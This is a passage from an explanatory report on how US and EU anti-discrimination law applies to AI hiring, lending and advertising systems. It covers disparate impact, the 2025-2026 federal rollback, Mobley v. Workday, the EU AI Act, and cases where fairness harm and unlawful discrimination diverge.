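In the United States, an applicant rejected by the screening model has to find the version without the column for time out of work and show that it performs as well. In the EU, once she has established a presumption of indirect discrimination, the employer has to show that it could not reasonably have achieved its aim with a less harmful method. Applicants rarely have access to the model or its data, so who has the burden of proof on alternatives could decide a case.

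| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Needed for disparate treatment but not for disparate impact | Not needed for direct or indirect discrimination |
| Justification of different treatment | Narrow exceptions, such as a genuine requirement of the job, which can never be race | Exceptions set out in legislation, wider for age |
| Justification of a neutral practice | In employment, job-relatedness and business necessity | A legitimate aim, pursued by appropriate and necessary means |
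| Less harmful alternative | The claimant must show that one exists | The employer or provider must show that none would do |
| Protected characteristics | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin, disability, and age from 40 at work; some statutes add others, such as family status in housing | Racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation |
| Areas of life | Separate statutes for employment, housing, credit and federally funded programmes, with different lists of characteristics | Race: work, education, healthcare, social protection, housing, goods and services. Sex: work, social security, goods and services. The other grounds: work and training |

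The table simplifies both US and EU law. American courts read "sex" in Title VII to include sexual orientation and gender identity, and states and cities often protect more traits than federal law does. EU directives set a minimum that member states may exceed. Britain, now outside the EU, keeps the same two categories in its Equality Act 2010, which lists nine protected characteristics and applies much more widely outside work.

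### Two purposes for the same rules

Judges and scholars disagree about what anti-discrimination law is for. One view, which legal scholars call the anticlassification principle, is that its purpose is to stop decision-makers from sorting people by race, sex and similar traits. Under this principle, sorting that favours a disadvantaged group is as objectionable as sorting that hurts one.

The rival view is that discrimination law exists to break down arrangements that keep some groups below others. The American scholar Owen Fiss published an influential version of this view in 1976, and later writers named it antisubordination. On this view, a neutral rule is wrong if it deepens a group's disadvantage, and taking race or sex into account to reduce such a disadvantage can be acceptable.

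The two views often lead to the same judgment. People who hold either view would condemn an employer who refuses to interview Black applicants. The views differ on what the company should do after it finds selection rates of 50% for men and 38% for women. Someone who holds the anticlassification view would object to a lower cut-off for women, while someone who holds the antisubordination view might accept it if women's low rate reflected a history of exclusion. It is harder to say how the two views apply to dropping the column for time out of work. The new rule treats men and women alike, but the company would have chosen it because of its effect on women.

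Disparate impact fits most naturally with antisubordination, since it concerns a practice's consequences for a group. Anticlassification can also justify it, as a way of catching employers who hide their intentions behind a neutral rule. The choice between these justifications affects how strict the legal test should be. If the aim is to remove needless barriers, an employer should have to show a real need for the practice, but if the aim is only to detect hidden intent, any plausible business reason may be enough.

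The difficulty with antisubordination is that someone has to decide which groups count as subordinate, and for how long. Anticlassification avoids that judgment but leaves in place disadvantages that nobody now intends, such as those Duke Power's diploma requirement could have preserved. EU law draws on both ideas. It starts from equal treatment of individuals but lets member states adopt "positive action" to compensate for disadvantages, within limits that the Court of Justice has enforced.

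The antisubordination view also resembles Corvi and colleagues' account of representational harm as the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy. But people seldom have grounds to sue over a demeaning image or the erasure of a group, because antidiscrimination statutes mostly cover jobs, homes, loans and services.

### The federal campaign against disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as they can. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026), the order emphasises that equal treatment under the law guarantees opportunity, not outcomes. This is roughly the anticlassification view. The Justice Department quotes the order as objecting that the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption"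 of discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups. Although a president cannot repeal a statute, he can decide how agencies write their rules and which cases they bring.

The Office of Legal Counsel made the legal argument in a 9 June 2026 opinion for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The Office starts from the Constitution, which forbids the government to discriminate by race but does not forbid neutral laws with unequal effects. The government may not evade that ban by pressuring private employers to discriminate on its behalf. The Office argues that disparate impact liability creates such pressure because nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so a cautious employer will track its results by race and adjust its decisions accordingly.

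In *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal* (2020), the law professor Gail Heriot, whom the Office cites on other points, also argues that it is hard to think of any real job qualification without a disparate impact on some group. She is probably right if any difference counts, however small. But this proves less than her title suggests, because an unequal effect only opens a case, and an employer with a sound reason for the practice can still win it.

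The Office does not conclude that courts should strike the doctrine down. It proposes to keep disparate impact as a device to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, and it reads each of the three steps with that purpose in mind:

- Claimants must show that the practice itself caused the disparity, and must allege facts to support this from the start of the case.
- Employers need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and diploma requirements are presumptively job related.
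- Claimants must prove that an alternative works just as well, counting its cost and other burdens. If its cost or effectiveness is open to reasonable debate, the employer wins.

If the screening model advanced equally good candidates at no extra cost without the column for time out of work, the company could still be liable for refusing to drop the column, because the refusal would suggest that the company wanted the gap. But on the Office's reading, the claim would fail if the company's experts could make a respectable case that dropping the column made the model slightly less accurate.

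The Office also holds that a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer might therefore be discriminating if it adopts an alternative because it narrows a racial gap, but refusing it might be evidence of a discriminatory motive. The Office's main example of this dilemma is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the 2009 case that a city lost after discarding a promotion test because of racial disparities in the results.

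*Griggs* is hard to reconcile with the idea of uncovering hidden intent, because the Supreme Court found Duke Power liable even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office answers that those findings were doubtful, given the company's segregated jobs and the timing of its test. That may be right as history, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the judgment, because the Court did not base its decision on doubts about the company's motives.

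### The replies, and what the opinion leaves in place

On 1 July, a group of former EEOC officials, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, called the opinion "legally flawed". The law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises their case. The officials point out that since 1964 Title VII has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of employment opportunities, so the statute was never only about motives. They add that the Supreme Court has enforced both disparate treatment and disparate impact for decades without finding that the two conflict. They argue that presuming selection procedures are job related contradicts the statute and would encourage employers to use criteria that nobody has checked. They also call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" for automated systems.

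Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reach a similar conclusion in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They say Title VII does not require racial proportionality and that the Office offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate.

The critics have the stronger case on the text of the statute. In 1991 Congress placed the burden of demonstrating job-relatedness and business necessity on employers. Presuming that tests and diploma requirements are job related shifts much of that burden back to claimants, roughly where *Wards Cove* had put it before 1991. The constitutional question is more open. The Supreme Court has said more than once that disparate impact could raise constitutional problems, but it has not decided whether it does. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the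 Court read another civil rights provision, section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, to impose liability only where circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office relies on *Callais* throughout. The former officials reply that redistricting is a very different setting, but the Court might still limit liability in employment cases the same way.

For now, the opinion guides the executive branch but does not bind the courts. Private and state claims can continue, so Husch Blackwell advises employers to keep applying the established disparate impact framework. The Office of Legal Counsel still accepts statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination. It says in a footnote that it does not address age claims, because age classifications are less suspect under the Constitution than racial ones.

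Someone with a disparate impact claim can probably expect little help from the federal government. On 30 June the EEOC withdrew its guidance on voluntary affirmative action, and it has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind the 1978 federal Uniform Guidelines on employee selection, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports.

Some states have moved the other way. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026), a statement from a fair housing group, reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable. Illinois has gone further, and since January 2026 its human rights law has forbidden employers to use AI that has the *effect* of discriminating against protected groups in decisions such as hiring.

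The Supreme Court may soon say more about how unequal effects relate to intent. In October it agreed to hear a case about four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. Parents claim that the district designed a race-neutral admissions policy to reduce the number of Asian American pupils. Lower courts dismissed the claim because these pupils' share of places still exceeded their share of applicants. According to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026), the justices will consider whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that a neutral policy intentionally discriminates against it.

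This dispute is again about baselines. Asian American pupils lost nothing if the baseline is the applicant pool. The parents want the courts to consider other evidence too, because otherwise a district could set a racial target, meet it, and escape any inquiry. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the ruling could affect how disparate impact works in employment.

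### Lending and housing

The change has gone furthest in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate, and since 1977 the regulation implementing it had recognised an "effects test", the lending version of disparate impact. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which now writes that regulation, replaced this language with a statement that the Act does not recognise the test. The accounting firm KPMG notes that the ban on disparate treatment remains. The rule took effect on 21 July, and it is unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau's reading, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

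Courts are likely to get the chance to review the rule, because the civil rights organisation National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to challenge it on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs, argues that the Bureau has gone against 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators, including the Bureau's own position under three earlier administrations.

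Housing law has changed less. The Department of Housing and Urban Development set out a disparate impact test in a 2013 regulation, and in 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims, as the housing finance association NCSHA recounts. In January 2026 the department proposed to remove its disparate impact regulations and leave the courts to decide what the Act requires. Claimants would lose a settled test, but the 2015 decision would still let them sue.

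A lender's legal exposure from a scoring model depends on the type of loan. Mortgages fall under the Fair Housing Act as well as the credit statute, so a lender whose model turns down far more Black applicants without good reason can still face a federal disparate impact claim. A car loan model with the same disparity falls only under the credit statute, where the Bureau now recognises only disparate treatment. An article in Mondaq advises lenders not to abandon disparate impact analysis, since many state laws also provide for disparate impact claims.

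### *Mobley v. Workday*

The case against Workday may become the main American test of how these doctrines apply to AI hiring tools. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used Workday's software. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that some of the rejections arrived within minutes of his application. Claims on behalf of Black applicants, women, disabled people and workers over 40 are still pending after the judge's ruling in June.

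The age claim has advanced furthest. In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for older applicants to join it as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. It is also the part of the case that the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not cover.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability. Its filings, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), are mostly about causation. The plaintiffs challenge three features: one compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and the third points recruiters to past applicants. Workday says that two companies built them, using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If so, it may be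 hard to treat them as one "particular employment practice" across hundreds of employers.

Workday also says that for the great majority of the people who joined the age claim, there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. It cites the plaintiffs' own declarations, which describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. This evidence is weaker than it may sound, because most job applications end in rejection or silence with or without AI. The relevant comparison is whether older applicants fared worse relative to younger ones at employers that had enabled a feature than at employers that had not.

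Nobody has yet produced that comparison for age. According to the filings, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over contain no ages, and the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. In fairness assessments, an attribute such as age is called a sensitive feature. A developer who lacked it could collect the data, but claimants depend largely on what the defendant and its customers have recorded.

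These are one side's arguments, and the court has not ruled on them. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she refuses to let applicants sue together, whether the software discriminates would remain undecided, but each applicant would have to sue alone to prove it, which few could afford.

### Laws written for AI

Most of the law described so far predates the software it now governs, but in 2024 Colorado passed an act specifically about AI. It required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from *algorithmic discrimination* in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. The act defined this as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that results from the use of an AI system and disfavours people on the basis of a protected characteristic. Its long list of characteristics included limited proficiency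 in English and reproductive health.

The phrase covered both disparate treatment and disparate impact, and it did not mention intent. But the word "unlawful" tied the definition to other law. A model that gave one group worse results met the definition only if someone established that the difference was illegal under an existing statute. The act added a duty to look for such discrimination in advance, whereas ordinary discrimination law is mostly enforced after someone brings a claim. Developers and users also had to keep documentation, and users had to assess their systems' impact.

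These duties never took effect. The legislature postponed them to June 2026, and in May 2026 it replaced the act with a new law that omits the definition of algorithmic discrimination and the related duty of care. The new law focuses on notice to people affected by automated decisions. Colorado's older civil rights statutes still forbid discrimination in hiring and housing, whether a person or a program makes the selection.

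The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes the preventive approach but does not create a new kind of discrimination. It classes AI for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk, among many other uses. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. This duty covers biases that are likely to affect health and safety, negatively affect fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

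That list is broader than discrimination law, because a bias can threaten someone's health or privacy without putting a protected group at a disadvantage. It is narrower than Fairlearn's idea of harm, because it does not cover every negative effect on a group. The Act does not define "bias" or set a fairness criterion or acceptable gap, so a provider must decide what to measure.

Measuring bias often requires data about race, health or religion, which EU data protection law restricts. Article 10 of the EU AI Act therefore lets providers of high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also limit access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

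A rejected applicant cannot win a discrimination case merely by showing that a provider neglected these duties. She would still seek a remedy under the equality directives and national law. But the provider's records could help her if they show that it knew of a disparity or never looked for one. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for its duties on recruitment and credit systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and letting developers use sensitive data to correct bias in other AI systems too.

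## Cases where harm and unlawful discrimination come apart

An AI system can leave a group worse off without anyone breaking discrimination law. An employer can also break that law even when the results show no harm to any group. The table sorts examples by whether the results show harm to a group and whether a court or equality body would probably find discrimination.

| | Probably unlawful | Probably lawful |
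|---|---|---|
| **Results show harm to a group** | Facebook shows job ads for typically female occupations mainly to women (EU) | A voice assistant misunderstands speakers of a dialect (US); an image search returns stereotypes; a hiring model marks down poor applicants; a police force sets a fitness test that the work requires and that more women than men fail |
| **Results show no harm to a group** | An employer promotes Black candidates at a higher rate than white ones, after a test that excluded more of them without good reason (US); a company announces that it will not hire immigrants, and none apply (EU); a manager demotes one employee for being heterosexual | A film service recommends Spanish-language films mainly to Spanish speakers, who want them |

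The unlawful examples in the bottom row still involve losses. Someone misses a promotion or decides not to apply, but comparing the groups' final results would not reveal these losses.

Harm and unlawful discrimination coincide in the case of Facebook's job ads. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that in February 2025 the Dutch equality body found indirect sex discrimination in how Meta, Facebook's owner, displayed the ads. According to Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, the body thought Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm. The French rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, which Meta rejected, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Neither finding binds Meta as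 a court judgment would. But EU law covers sex discrimination at work, and the ads can cause an allocation harm because people rarely apply for jobs they never hear about.

### Failures in consumer products

A voice assistant that misunderstands Black speakers of African American English about twice as often as white speakers causes a quality-of-service harm, but the Black speakers probably have no claim under US federal law. Title VII covers jobs, and the federal rules on public accommodations cover places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres. An 1866 statute on contracts covers consumer purchases, but only if the seller intentionally discriminates by race.

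If an employer used the same software to score recorded interviews, Title VII would apply, and rejected Black applicants could bring a disparate impact claim. The error rates would be the same in both cases, so whether there is a claim depends on the area of life in which the software is used.

EU rules on racial and ethnic discrimination cover goods and services, so whether someone has a claim depends more on the protected characteristic. The Court of Justice treats ethnic origin as a combination of factors, including language and traditions. A speech recogniser that fails Roma speakers might therefore put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, which its maker would have to justify. Someone with a strong Bavarian accent would probably have no claim, however often the software failed. Courts have not settled how much worse a service must work for one group before the difference counts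 as a particular disadvantage.

Stereotyped images are harder to fit into discrimination law. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, notes that in 2016 a Google image search for "three black teenagers" returned many police mugshots, while "three white teenagers" returned happy white children. Google said the results reflected content from across the web. Zuiderveen Borgesius accepts that this may be true but says the pictures could still influence people's beliefs.

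That influence is the representational harm, and it falls on Black teenagers whether or not they use Google. But a Black user and a white user who typed the same words could see the same pictures, so it is hard to name anyone Google treated less favourably. Google also did not refuse anyone a job, a home or a loan. Claims about sex stereotypes, such as a page of male chief executives, face a further obstacle in EU law, because its directive on goods and services excludes the content of media and advertising. The race directive has no such exclusion, but a claimant would still have to explain how the results made the service worse for one ethnic group.

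### Facebook's advertising

Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, use Facebook to show how much US discrimination law depends on the area of life involved. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that advertisers could exclude Facebook users by "ethnic affinity". The private class actions and federal housing department charges that followed concerned only ads for housing, jobs and credit. Facebook then restricted demographic targeting for those ads and left it in place for others.

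A landlord could therefore no longer use the tool to hide a flat from Black users, but the seller of a cheap phone plan could still hide the plan from them. Missing a flat is usually worse than missing a phone plan, so the law's list of areas roughly follows how serious the losses are, though an ad for a good college could matter more to someone's life than an ad for a credit card. Xiang and Raji conclude that bias in ad targeting and recommendation is potentially immoral but "not generally illegal".

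That conclusion may be too broad for some local laws. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, alleges that Meta's software steers for-profit college ads disproportionately to Black users and public college ads disproportionately to white users. In July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia refused to dismiss the case, *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

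The complaint separates targeting, in which advertisers and Meta choose an audience, from delivery, in which Meta alone decides which members of that audience see the ad. The Center's case is about delivery, so removing an advertiser's option to exclude a race would not address it. According to the complaint, the steering harms Black users by depriving them of information about public colleges and by stigmatising them as less able students.

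Three features of the law helped the Center at this stage:

- The District's Human Rights Act covers anyone who provides access to a service, with or without a physical location, so it can apply to a social network.
- The judge let the Center argue disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination.
- She held that Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what other people post, did not justify dismissal, because the Center objects to the steering and not to the content of the ads.

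At this stage a judge must assume the allegations are true, so nobody has yet established that Meta's software steers college ads by race. But the order shows that Xiang and Raji's answer depends on where the user lives.

European law can reach further than US federal law. In 2023 the Dutch equality body considered Breeze, a dating app that suspected its own matching algorithm of discriminating against dark-skinned users. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) explain in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* that the body found the suspicion justified and decided that Breeze had to prevent the discrimination. Getting fewer matches can be a real loss, but an American user would struggle to find a federal statute that covers it.

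### People whom no statute protects

Even in hiring, a discrimination claim must rest on a protected characteristic. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, imagines a company whose software learns to look for employees who are rarely late. Poorer people tend to live further from the city centre and depend on unreliable transport, so the software would mark them down. Poverty itself is not a protected characteristic under Title VII or the EU's equality directives.

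If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, the software hurts them too, and they might have a claim based on national or ethnic origin. But the disadvantage looks smaller when the claimant has to measure it by origin rather than by district. For example, if the model advances 30% of applicants from poor districts and 50% of everyone else, the ratio of selection rates is 0.60. If 60% of applicants with an immigrant background live in poor districts, compared with 20% of other applicants, the model advances 38% of the first group and 46% of the second, a ratio of 0.83.

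That is above 80%, the level below which US agencies generally flag a gap, but the model disadvantages poor applicants as much as before. A poor applicant without an immigrant background could not rely on even the weaker figure.

The law is less uniform in Europe. As Zuiderveen Borgesius notes, the European Convention on Human Rights forbids discrimination on grounds that include "property", "social origin" and "other status". However, the Convention binds states, and its ban on discrimination covers only the rights the Convention protects, so it is little direct help against a private employer. Some national laws go further. France forbids employers to discriminate by place of residence, or because of vulnerability resulting from someone's economic situation, so the applicant with the long commute might have a claim there.

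People can also fall outside the law's protection because of their age. An employer whose model scores 25-year-olds lower because of their age does not breach the US federal age discrimination statute, which protects only workers aged 40 and over. EU law protects younger workers too, so an employer there would have to justify using the same model.

AI makes such gaps more important because it can sort people into new groups. A lender might learn from its model that people who fill in forms late at night repay less often. If that habit is unrelated to any protected characteristic, these people have no discrimination claim, and they may not even know they have been grouped. Zuiderveen Borgesius argues that such sorting could still be unfair, for instance if it reinforces social inequality, and suggests considering new rules for particular sectors. An assessor looking for harm could already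 include these groups, but would first have to discover them, because they are not on any list of protected characteristics.

### A physical test that the job requires

Even where the law covers both the group and the area of life, a practice that disadvantages that group can be lawful if the employer can justify it. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (2002), a US appeals court considered a Philadelphia transit police force's requirement that applicants run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. Far more women than men failed. The court upheld the requirement after evidence that people who passed the run met the job's physical standards 70% to 90% of the time, compared with 5% to 20% for people who failed it.

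By those figures, the running test still harmed some applicants. A minority of those who failed could have done the work, and women were more likely than men to be among them. In the terms used for the screening model, these applicants were false negatives. The court accepted such errors because the test separated good candidates from poor ones well enough.

A similar test can be unlawful if the employer makes it too hard. In *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006), a sausage plant in Iowa introduced a lifting test that 97% of men and 38% of women passed. Women's share of new hires fell from 46% to 15%. The company said it wanted to reduce injuries, but it lost the case, partly because the test was considerably harder than the job.

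Evidence about the work distinguished these two cases, which selection rates alone could not have done. That evidence would also matter to a harm assessment. An employer that wanted to reduce the harm could do more than the law usually requires, such as buying lifting equipment or offering training before the test.

European courts also consider what the job requires. *Kalliri* (2017) concerned a Greek rule that all police recruits, men and women, be at least 1.70 metres tall. The Court of Justice accepted that some police work needs physical fitness, but doubted that the height rule was necessary, since the police could test fitness directly. In an American case, the claimant would have had to propose direct testing as an alternative.

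### Equal promotions after an unequal test

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982, available on FindLaw), the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer can't defend an unequal test by pointing to its final selection results. A state agency required candidates for permanent supervisor posts to pass a written exam. Of 48 Black candidates, 26 passed. Their pass rate of about 54% was roughly 68% of the rate among the 259 white candidates.

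Winnie Teal and three other Black employees had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years before they failed the exam and sued. About a month before the trial, the agency promoted 11 Black candidates and 35 white candidates. These were 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white candidates who had taken the exam.

The Court held, by five votes to four, that these results did not defeat the claim. Title VII protects "any individual", and promoting other Black employees did nothing for those the exam had excluded. The agency could still win by proving that the exam was job related. The decision rested on both the individual claim and the exam's role as a pass-or-fail barrier.

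Justice Lewis Powell objected that because the claimants had used the group's pass rates to prove discrimination, the agency should have been able to answer with the group's promotion rates. This is a strong objection to the majority's logic, because disparate impact has no meaning without a comparison of groups. But the majority had a practical point too, because if good final results were a complete defence, an employer could keep a useless exam and compensate by favouring members of the same group who passed.

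The ruling matters for software that handles only one stage of hiring. In the earlier example, a company's screening model advanced 300 of 600 men and 152 of 400 women. If recruiters then hired 30 of those men and 20 of those women, the final selection rate would be 5% for both groups. An engineer who checked only the hires would find demographic parity, but the 248 women rejected by the model could still challenge its use, and the company might have to show that the model's scores were job related.

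An assessor of fairness-related harm can check each stage, and a careful one would. But the agencies that wrote the Uniform Guidelines said they would usually not act against one component if the whole process had no adverse impact, though individuals could still sue. *Teal* also fits poorly with the Office of Legal Counsel's view of disparate impact as a way to uncover hidden intent. An agency that promotes Black candidates at 1.7 times the white rate hardly seems to be trying to exclude them, and the *Teal* majority said that balanced results can sometimes help an employer rebut a charge of intentional discrimination. If the Supreme Court adopts the Office's view, it may narrow or overrule *Teal*.

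Unequal stages can also be hidden inside a single model. In the thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) describes models that favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the effects cancel out. Ferrara proposes a test that calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict people's group from those contributions. If the second model predicts better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the original model treats the groups differently.

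That would be useful evidence, but it would not establish disparate treatment, which legally requires intent. The second model could also succeed simply because the groups have different work histories and the original model applied one formula to all of them. *Teal* probably doesn't apply to a feature that only lowers a score, because such a feature doesn't exclude anyone by itself.

### A refusal to hire with no rejected applicant

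Group figures are of no use if nobody applies. In the European Court of Justice case *Centrum voor gelijkheid van kansen en voor racismebestrijding v Firma Feryn NV* (2008), usually called *Feryn*, a Belgian door installer was recruiting fitters. Its director said publicly that he could not employ "immigrants" because customers did not want them in their homes. Belgium's equality body sued, but a local court dismissed the case because there was no evidence that the company had turned anyone away over their ethnic origin.

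Ireland and the United Kingdom supported that approach, arguing that there could be no direct discrimination without an identifiable complainant. The European Court of Justice disagreed, holding that an employer directly discriminates when it publicly refuses to recruit people of a certain ethnic origin, because the statement is likely to deter them from applying. The Court also held that such statements are enough to presume a discriminatory recruitment policy, unless the employer shows that it did not recruit that way in practice.

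*Feryn* involves a harm as well as a breach of the law, since the people who stayed away lost a chance of work. But the selection rate for a group with no applicants is undefined (zero divided by zero), so an audit of the company's hiring records would have nothing to report. Job ads that never reach women cause a similar problem, because the women do not appear in the employer's data and usually do not know what they missed.

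The rules on who may bring a case therefore matter. The European Court of Justice left them to national law, and Belgium allows its equality body to sue without a victim. In the Dutch case about Facebook's job ads, a women's rights foundation requested the assessment, according to MediaLaws.

American law would also prohibit much of what the Belgian director did. Title VII forbids job notices that express a racial preference, and people who can prove that a discriminatory policy deterred them from applying may count as victims. It is less clear whether a remark to a newspaper counts as a job notice. A private organisation suing in federal court would normally need to show that it or a member was injured, so a federal agency could more easily bring a case like *Feryn*.

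### Claims from majority groups

Some people who bring discrimination claims belong to groups that a fairness assessor might not think to examine. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, had worked for Ohio's youth services department since 2004. In 2019 she applied for a promotion, but the department turned her down and then demoted her. It gave her old job to a gay man and later chose a gay woman for the post Ames had wanted.

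Ames sued for discrimination based on sexual orientation. The lower courts held that, as a member of a majority group, she had to show "background circumstances" suggesting that the department was the unusual employer that discriminates against the majority. Statistics about its past decisions or evidence that the people who demoted her were gay might have been enough, but she had neither, so the courts ruled against her.

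In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that extra requirement, as SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* records. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that Title VII gives every individual the same protection. The decision affects lawsuits in 20 states and the District of Columbia, according to PBS's *Supreme Court sides with Ohio woman in making it easier to claim*. The Court sent Ames's case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Ohio had discriminated against her.

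Ames's case also depends on her individual claim, so she could win without any evidence that the department, or employers in general, treat heterosexual people badly. A harm assessment starts with groups, so if it found no gap between heterosexual and gay employees, the assessors would have no reason to look into her demotion.

A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), criticises the ruling on antisubordination grounds. It argues that women, racial minorities and gay people face more discrimination at work, so a test that infers discrimination from circumstantial evidence should take that difference into account. This is a reasonable argument about probabilities across the whole workforce, but a weaker reason to demand more evidence from one employee, because her case depends on what happened in one department.

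Xiang and Raji pointed out the same symmetry six years earlier. US law on race and sex protects white people and men as well, though AI researchers often describe protected classes as minority or marginalised groups. Xiang and Raji advise researchers to consider whether they would want a majority group to use their fairness definitions against a minority.

*Ames* was a disparate treatment case, so it does not settle how far a majority group can rely on disparate impact. If a hiring model advanced far fewer men than women without anyone intending it, a comparison of selection rates would flag the gap just as it would if women were behind. Men who sued could cite Justice Jackson's quotation of *Griggs*, the founding disparate impact case, for the principle that Title VII forbids preferences for any group, "minority or majority". Their opponents could answer that the purpose of *Griggs* was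 to remove barriers that had favoured white employees, and that the doctrine should keep to that purpose.

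## The argument for defining unfairness by harm, and its objections

An engineer who finds a gap between two groups could ask whether the system breaks the law, whether it is biased, or whether it hurts anyone. Fairlearn's maintainers would start with whether it hurts anyone. Fairlearn's user guide and style guide give the reasons in scattered remarks, which fit together roughly as follows:

1. AI systems behave unfairly for many reasons, some social and some technical, and these are hard to separate.
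2. An unfair result affects people whatever caused it.
3. Developers can measure a system's effects but can seldom establish what anyone intended.
4. "Bias" means different things to different people.
5. Anti-discrimination law covers only some effects and some groups.

The conclusion is that developers should organise fairness work around harm. The guides state the points about causes, bias and the law fairly openly, but the other two are implicit in the choice to define unfairness by its impact.

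### Whether a repair needs a cause

Suppose a speech recogniser fails on a dialect because its developers had few recordings of it. They had recorded their own colleagues, and the company employs few people who speak the dialect. An engineer could call this a technical fault, a social one or both, but the label doesn't help the people who can't use the product.

But anyone who wants to fix the recogniser needs to know why it fails. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe a case from Universal Credit, a British benefit that falls as income rises. The software counted a claimant's wages over a rolling month starting on the date of the claim. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to have earned £2,000 in a month, and so lose money she needed. Comparing payments across groups might have shown that some claimants were losing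 out, but not that the dates were the cause.

A gap between groups can also suggest the wrong remedy. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) breaks down the figures for a handful of departments, and women had the higher admission rate in all but two. More women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Training admissions staff not to undervalue women would therefore have done little to close the gap, but adding places in those departments might have helped.

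None of this counts against defining unfairness by harm, provided that developers go on to look for the cause. Obermeyer and colleagues did this with the care-management score, finding first the harm, then its cause, then a repair. Ferrara offers a statistical test for a similar purpose. It removes whatever the task-relevant features can explain from both a ranking and people's group membership, then checks whether the two are still associated. But somebody has to decide which features are relevant. If an auditor accepts time out of work as relevant to a job, a model that gives women lower scores because of it will pass the test.

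### Whether the wrong lies in the harm

Philosophers who study discrimination agree that it usually harms people, but they disagree about whether the harm is what makes it wrong. If it isn't, defining unfairness by harm could miss wrongs that leave nobody worse off.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives a test case in which an employer fires a woman because he dislikes women. She soon finds a better-paid job. He persuades everyone that he fired her for poor work, and the firing has no effect on the position of women in general. He still seems to have wronged her, but it is hard to explain why in terms of harm.

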